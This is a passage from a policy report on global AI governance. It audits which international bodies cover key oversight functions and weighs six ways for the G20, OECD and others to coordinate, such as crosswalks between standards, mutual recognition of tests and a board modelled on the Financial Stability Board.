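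Countries outside the clubs have some leverage as customers. Macron argued in a message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain market access. Mottley wants to make it a condition of purchase that buyers can switch a system off. Barbados is too small to impose such terms on OpenAI alone, but governments that bought together, for instance through the African Union, would be harder to refuse. They would need to agree on the terms first, and be ready for the kind of American pressure the EU has faced over its digital rules.

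## Finding the gaps and overlaps, and coordinating the bodies

Countries that bargain together still have to decide what to ask for, and that depends on which jobs nobody is doing. Checking, one function at a time, whether any single body could carry it out works better than counting institutions, because several may discuss a subject on which none can act. In Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert studies of aviation, nuclear, climate and financial institutions, company executives likewise conclude that functions matter more than choosing one institution to copy.

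### An audit in four tests

The audit has five steps:

1. Describe the function as a task that somebody could fail to perform. An auditor can check whether governments received a warning within a day, but not whether anyone "promoted transparency".
2. List the bodies that work on the task and pick the strongest.
3. Apply the four tests below to that body, using its founding texts and its record so far.
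4. Call the function covered only if the body passes all four.
5. Record the evidence and the date, ask a second person to score independently, and repeat the audit every year.

The tests are:

- Mandate: governments have given the body this task in a published text.
- States: the United States and China, which host most frontier developers, both belong to it.
- Information: it regularly receives the facts it needs, in a form that others can check.
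- Consequence: a state or company that does not comply loses something more than its good name.

A single body has to pass all four, because a mandate in one body and information in another are of little use unless the two work together. The scores in the table are this report's own, as of 4 December 2026.

| Function | Strongest body | Mandate | States | Information | Consequence | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
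| Principles, with follow-up | OECD | Yes | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Developer reporting | OECD, on behalf of the G7 | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| Model testing | Network of AI institutes | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| Supply control | Pax Silica | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| Incident response | US–China channel | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Scientific assessment | UN scientific panel | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
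| Limits on dangerous development | None | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 of 28 |

None of the seven functions is covered. Governments have given international bodies mandates for six of them, but none of these bodies can penalize non-compliance. UNESCO had the same difficulty with its AI Recommendation. Roberts and colleagues report that by 2023, fewer than a quarter of the states that had adopted it had worked with UNESCO on the policy tools, and the rest faced no repercussions.

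Some consequences exist outside the table. The United States can refuse to sell chips, but it sets its export rules itself, not through Pax Silica. The EU can fine developers, but its AI Office applies the law of one jurisdiction. If the office counted as an international body, developer reporting would have three passes instead of one, but it would still fail on states because neither the United States nor China belongs to the EU. EU rules do reach American and Chinese companies when they sell in Europe.

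On principles, the G20 would tie with the OECD, because it passes the test on states but fails the one on information. Together they would pass three tests, which is a good argument for coordinating existing bodies before founding new ones. Coordination alone cannot help them pass the test on consequence, since neither body has a penalty to impose.

The UN panel's pass on states is debatable. The United States and China both belong to the General Assembly, which appointed the panel, and the test requires only membership. But the United States voted against the appointments, and a government that rejects a panel may ignore its findings and not encourage its companies to help. A stricter auditor would fail the panel and reduce the total to eight. Scientific assessment would remain uncovered in either case, but the difference should matter to a donor deciding whether to support the panel.

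The consequence test is also a poor fit for scientific assessment, because nobody has to comply with a scientific report. The nearest equivalent would be a penalty for developers that withhold evidence from the panel, which no government has proposed.

### When overlap is useful

Several bodies work on most of these functions, yet none of the functions is covered. An additional body mainly adds meetings unless it brings in a state, information or a method that the others lack.

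One benefit of overlap is that governments can turn to another forum when one stalls. For example, when the United States blocked the plan for an AI panel at the G7, the plan's sponsors moved to the OECD and saved part of it as the Global Partnership on AI.

Something similar happened in 2026. Nineteen days after G20 ministers did not address severe risks at Chapel Hill, leaders from 20 countries did so in the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. There is no evidence that the ministers' omission prompted the Call, but the leaders were able to take up the subject without the G20. The Call's supporters did not need Washington's consent, though without it they could not commit the United States, where most of the relevant developers are based.

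Overlap also allows experimentation. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) analysed 327 documents published between 2015 and 2024 by the African Union, the G20, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC). They used a language model for the first round of coding, then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand.

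Turobov and colleagues found that the forums often tackle the same problem with different tools. To reduce bias in algorithms, for example, APEC uses supervised trials, ASEAN wants fairness safeguards when systems go into use, and the African Union wants data that reflect African cultures. The researchers call this "functional equivalence" and argue that countries can make their systems work together without adopting the same rules.

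The documents are good evidence of shared aims, but they record what governments intended, so they cannot show that the tools work equally well. The four forums are also not independent, since Indonesia belongs to three of them and the same officials may carry ideas from one to the next. The ten themes that all four forums put first include the digital economy, gender equality and climate policy, but not safety. The forums may therefore agree on a great deal but have tried very little that bears on advanced AI.

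An experiment is useful only if somebody compares the results. If ASEAN tested models in its members' languages and published both the failures and the successes, the African Union could decide whether to copy the method. No institution is currently responsible for making such comparisons.

### When overlap does harm

Duplicate work is the easiest kind of harm to document. Radu (2024), in *The G20 and Global AI Governance*, sorted 28 initiatives by how firmly they commit anyone:

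- Nine were non-binding statements or guidance.
- Seventeen created something more lasting, such as an expert body, an action plan or a monitoring tool.
- Two were binding law: the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention.

Eleven of the 28 were observatories or indices, which track AI policy and technology or rank countries. They outnumbered the binding laws by more than five to one. Many began in late 2023 and early 2024, and Radu doubts whether all of them can last beyond their first round of funding.

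Some of these projects only appear to duplicate each other. One index measures surveillance, another how ready governments are to use AI, and a third democratic values. Researchers on the African and Latin American projects may also notice things that researchers in Paris or California miss. The waste is mainly in collecting the same facts more than once, for instance when officials describe the same national AI strategy for several databases. The projects could avoid this by sharing a set of basic data, and each could still draw its own conclusions.

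Conflicting rules do more damage than repeated questionnaires. Every G20 member supports fairness in AI. Roberts and colleagues point out that applying this principle in the EU involves bans on facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognise ethnicity in the name of social stability. The AI Act as adopted bans only some uses of facial recognition, but the contrast holds. A company may be unable to sell the same product in both places, although both governments can claim to follow the same principle.

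An auditor should call a difference between rules a conflict only when one government requires what another forbids, because only then does a company or country have to choose between them. California and New York set different deadlines for incident reports, but these don't conflict, because a company that meets the shorter deadline meets both.

Forum shopping is harder to prove because it depends on motive. Roberts and colleagues point out that companies can choose among four bodies that work on technical standards for AI, but they do not name a company that has shopped among them or establish how often this happens.

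The evidence about governments is stronger. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance warned against paralysing AI with regulation. A year later the United States lost the vote on the UN panel. In September 2026 it took its case against new oversight bodies to the G20 (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). It chaired the G20 and supplied the first draft, and no majority could overrule it.

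This looks like forum shopping, but the chair came to the United States by rotation, and American officials had made much the same argument elsewhere. They also got less than they asked for, since the principles that the G20 published contain no advice against new bodies. That may be because other members could withhold their consent too, which reduces what a state gains from choosing a forum that decides by consensus.

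China also favours the forum that suits it. It wants the UN to be the main channel, and developing countries have most of the votes in the General Assembly. The two preferences together are more harmful than either alone, because each government can dismiss an unwelcome result as the work of the wrong institution.

### Six ways to coordinate

The table compares six arrangements, starting with those that need the fewest governments to agree.

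| Arrangement | Who must agree | Main cost | Gap it narrows | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping one standard onto another | Nobody, if both texts are public | A few analysts, with updates when a text changes | Repeated paperwork and unnoticed conflicts | Subjects that neither text mentions |
| Shared secretariat | Members of the bodies concerned | Less independence for each body | Related information held in separate places | Missing states |
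| Mutual recognition | Authorities that would accept each other's results | Shared secrets and less control over decisions | Scarce specialists repeating the same tests | Countries without trusted testers |
| OECD as expert hub | G20 members for the mandate, OECD members for the budget | Staff time and dependence on the G20's host | China's absence from follow-up | Consequences |
| G20 coordinating committee | All G20 members | A charter and permanent staff | Nobody responsible for the regime as a whole | Consequences |
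| Board like the Financial Stability Board | G20 leaders and national regulators | Staff, and reviews of members' own rules | Political promises that no regulator carries out | Countries with no rules to enforce |

Three governments can do most to help or hinder any of these. The United States opposes new institutions for governing AI and intends to keep its controls on chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, indicated at Chapel Hill that he saw no reason to ease them, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*.

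In the same week, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using "safety boundaries" to assert control over AI, Business Standard reports. The post is not formal policy, but it suggests that China might distrust a common safety standard drafted by Americans. The EU wants close international coordination against AI threats, according to InfoCom, but it also has its own AI Act to protect.

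### Mapping one standard onto another

A map of this kind, often called a crosswalk, lists each requirement in one text beside its counterpart in another. A developer can then see which parts of its Hiroshima report it could also use to comply with European law. The OECD has done this for companies in its due diligence guidance, and any university or think tank could do the same with other public texts.

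Of the six arrangements, this one should meet the least resistance. In their joint statement from Chapel Hill, G20 ministers recognised that AI could improve how trading partners compare standards and data from safety and performance tests. The United States can present the arrangement as cutting red tape. The EU gives up nothing, because companies would still have to obey the AI Act, and China can take part without accepting anyone else's rules.

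A crosswalk can mislead if it matches words instead of effects. The word "fairness" appears in both European and Chinese policy, and a table that paired the two entries would hide the conflict over facial recognition. Analysts should therefore compare what each rule makes a company do, and leave a visible blank where a framework has no matching rule. For example, the G7's Hiroshima Code asks developers to consider whether a model could help people make weapons, but the Carolina Principles contain no equivalent. Such blanks show negotiators what is missing, but they still have to agree on how to fill them.

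### Sharing a secretariat

Bodies with separate memberships can share staff. In finance, the Bank for International Settlements in Basel hosts both the Financial Stability Board and the committee that sets standards for bank supervision. The OECD hosted the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI, which probably made it easier for the two to merge later.

The most useful link to build now would be between the Hiroshima reporting framework and the network of AI institutes. Developers describe their tests to the OECD, and the institutes run their own tests, but nobody has the job of comparing the two. Staff who served both could ask a developer why its report omits a weakness that an institute found. They would need strict confidentiality rules, because developers may show testers less if they suspect the results will appear in a public report.

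The United States might accept a shared secretariat more readily than a new body, since it would not add another institution. It could still object to international staff handling unpublished results on American models. The EU belongs to the network and takes part in the OECD's work, so it has little to lose. China belongs to neither and could not block the plan, but it would see the plan as another arrangement among a selected group of states.

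### Recognising each other's tests

The Chapel Hill texts offer little support for mutual recognition of AI tests. Ministers recognised only that AI-based comparison has "the potential to minimize duplicative testing", and did not promise to accept any particular result.

Experience with medicines suggests that the next step will take time. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories. The provision did not take effect for all EU countries until 2019, after officials had spent years assessing each other's inspectorates. Drug inspectors already had established methods and legal powers, whereas AI testers are still working out how to score an agent's behaviour.

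Governments could begin with one kind of test and two institutes. The British and American institutes are the obvious pair for testing unreleased models, because both already have access to some of them. They might agree to accept each other's results on hacking ability for six months, while each repeats a sample of the other's tests. If the repeated results differ widely, this small trial will have shown that the institutes are not ready to rely on each other's results.

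The US government has reason to support an arrangement that spares American companies repeated tests, as long as the tests remain voluntary. The EU could treat a foreign result as evidence under the AI Act, but it would have to change the law to let another country make the final decision. An agreement with China is much less likely, because China is not in the network and is suspicious of the purpose of American safety standards. Even a successful scheme would not help countries whose languages and local risks the trusted institutes' tests do not cover.

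### Using the OECD as an expert hub

Roberts and colleagues want an expert body to develop goals that scattered institutions can share. They would prefer a UN body but doubt it is viable. They also considered Britain's AI Safety Institute, but it had a lukewarm reception because one country set it up alone. They recommend the OECD as a "stopgap", with the G20 giving it specific projects.

The OECD's tasks might include developing indicators of good governance, ranking AI's economic impact, drafting frameworks for harmonising policy and advising on how to reduce particular risks. This work would give governments better evidence, and those that compared badly would feel pressure from the others. Because the recommendation concerns AI's economic and social effects, it would not equip the OECD to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so the testing institutes would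 still have to do that.

International tax is the main precedent. In 2013 the G20 backed an OECD plan against corporate tax avoidance, and China and other non-members later took part on an equal footing. By the end of 2021, more than 130 jurisdictions had agreed on a minimum corporate tax. But in January 2025 President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted it. A G20 mandate can therefore bring non-members into the OECD's work, but it may not make a large member carry out what was agreed.

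The present G20 host is unlikely to give such a mandate, since it left the OECD out of the Chapel Hill texts and the OECD's head off the Miami guest list. Long service to the G20 does not guarantee a place either. The hosts also left out the head of the International Monetary Fund, although the Fund stresses in its annual report for 2026 that it has advised the G20 since the group's founding, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale la summitul* (2026).

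China still prefers the UN, although Roberts and colleagues noted in 2024 that it was working more with the OECD. The EU should find the plan easiest, because its AI Act already borrows the OECD's definition of an AI system. The United Kingdom could revive the idea when it takes the G20 chair in 2027, but the United States would have to agree to the mandate in the G20 and the budget in the OECD.

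### A coordinating committee in the G20

Around the time governments founded the Global Partnership in 2020, Jelinek, Wallach and Kerimi proposed a more ambitious body, a G20 Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence, in a policy brief published by the Global Solutions Initiative. The committee would keep track of the other institutions, connect their work and divide tasks among them, but it would not regulate companies.

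The committee would have four features:

- Coordination: it would link the G20's own groups with outside institutions, and could help to prepare international agreements.
- Accountable procedures: it would follow published rules, including a way to carry on when members disagree.
- Foresight: it would monitor risks, give early warnings, and examine where existing rules agree, conflict or leave gaps.
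- Public consultation: a separate secretariat would bring in civil society and countries outside the G20.

The foresight task is in effect a permanent version of the audit above, and no institution does it now. Much of the rest of the proposal looks burdensome for a group with no staff. It includes a chartered committee that convenes heads of state and other representatives, an advisory group, a working group, a "policy incubator" and an observatory. Radu already counts 11 observatories and indices, so another could add to the duplication that the committee is meant to reduce.

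Jelinek, Wallach and Kerimi expected resistance because large powers might fear losing influence, G20 members have long been reluctant to reform the group, and big companies might want to keep their informal access to it. They therefore suggested starting with a lighter Coordinating Forum, in which participation would be voluntary but regular and which would not require the G20 to change its structure. Radu also makes a modest recommendation, a coordination plan that keeps the G20's work in line with the UN's.

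Some researchers are more confident that the G20 can play this part. Turobov and colleagues describe it as a "diplomatic hub" that gets rivals to agree on minimum standards. They studied the years to 2024, and for most of that time the hosts were non-Western countries that wanted a broad agenda. By July 2026, anonymous sources were describing the agenda as hollowed out by the United States and the Miami summit as a backdrop for a Trump–Xi meeting (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). The cut in working groups is consistent with their account.

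The US has asked the G20 not to build institutions like the full committee. China might tolerate it as a supplement to the UN but is unlikely to accept it as the main coordinator. The EU has the most to gain, since a map of gaps and conflicts would help it defend the AI Act as an answer to new problems. Even supportive members would have to negotiate a charter in a group whose foreign ministers could not agree on a joint text in Atlanta. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said there that it was "very difficult to agree on a common line", The Rio Times reported.

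The lighter forum has better prospects. Britain could invite officials from the OECD, the UN and the testing network to meet several times during 2027 and publish a single list of what each body is doing. The list would be useful even if the United States did not take part, but it would soon be of little use unless the next host agreed to keep it up to date.

### Learning from the Financial Stability Board

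The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in April 2009, after the financial crisis, by strengthening an earlier forum. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators. They agree standards by consensus, review whether each country applies them, and report to the G20. The standards are not legally binding, but the members have the power to enforce them in their own countries.

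For example, since 2011 the board has published a list of banks whose failure could endanger the world economy. The list is not binding, but national regulators require those banks to hold extra capital, which costs the banks money.

A board for AI could work the same way. Each year, regulators and testing institutes might list the developers whose models pose the greatest danger, and each government would then require more of the listed developers on its territory, such as outside tests and prompt incident reports. Every function in the audit lacks a consequence, and this arrangement comes closest of the six to supplying one.

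Microsoft supports part of the comparison. It lists managing emerging risks to global stability, as the board does in finance, among the functions that AI needs. Microsoft would also save money if national rules were compatible. But a list of dangerous developers might include its partners, so it may support the general idea without supporting this version.

The weak point is at the national level. The financial board brought together regulators who already had powers over banks, but the White House relies on voluntary tests of AI models before release, according to InfoCom. American officials would therefore have no binding federal test to apply to a company on the list. The US would probably also object to creating a new board. China belongs to the financial board and knows how it works, but might refuse to let foreigners review its oversight of Chinese developers. The EU already has rules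 it could apply, and would want the list to match its own category of models with systemic risk.

The Financial Stability Board could take on a small part of this immediately. Its chair has warned finance ministers about AI-driven cyber risk, and in April 2025 the board published a common format for financial firms to report cyberattacks and other disruptions. The ministers could ask the board to record when AI caused or worsened an incident. American, Chinese and European authorities are all members, so they would not need to create or join a new body. But the reports would cover only incidents at financial firms, not an attack on a hospital or a near miss in a developer's laboratory.
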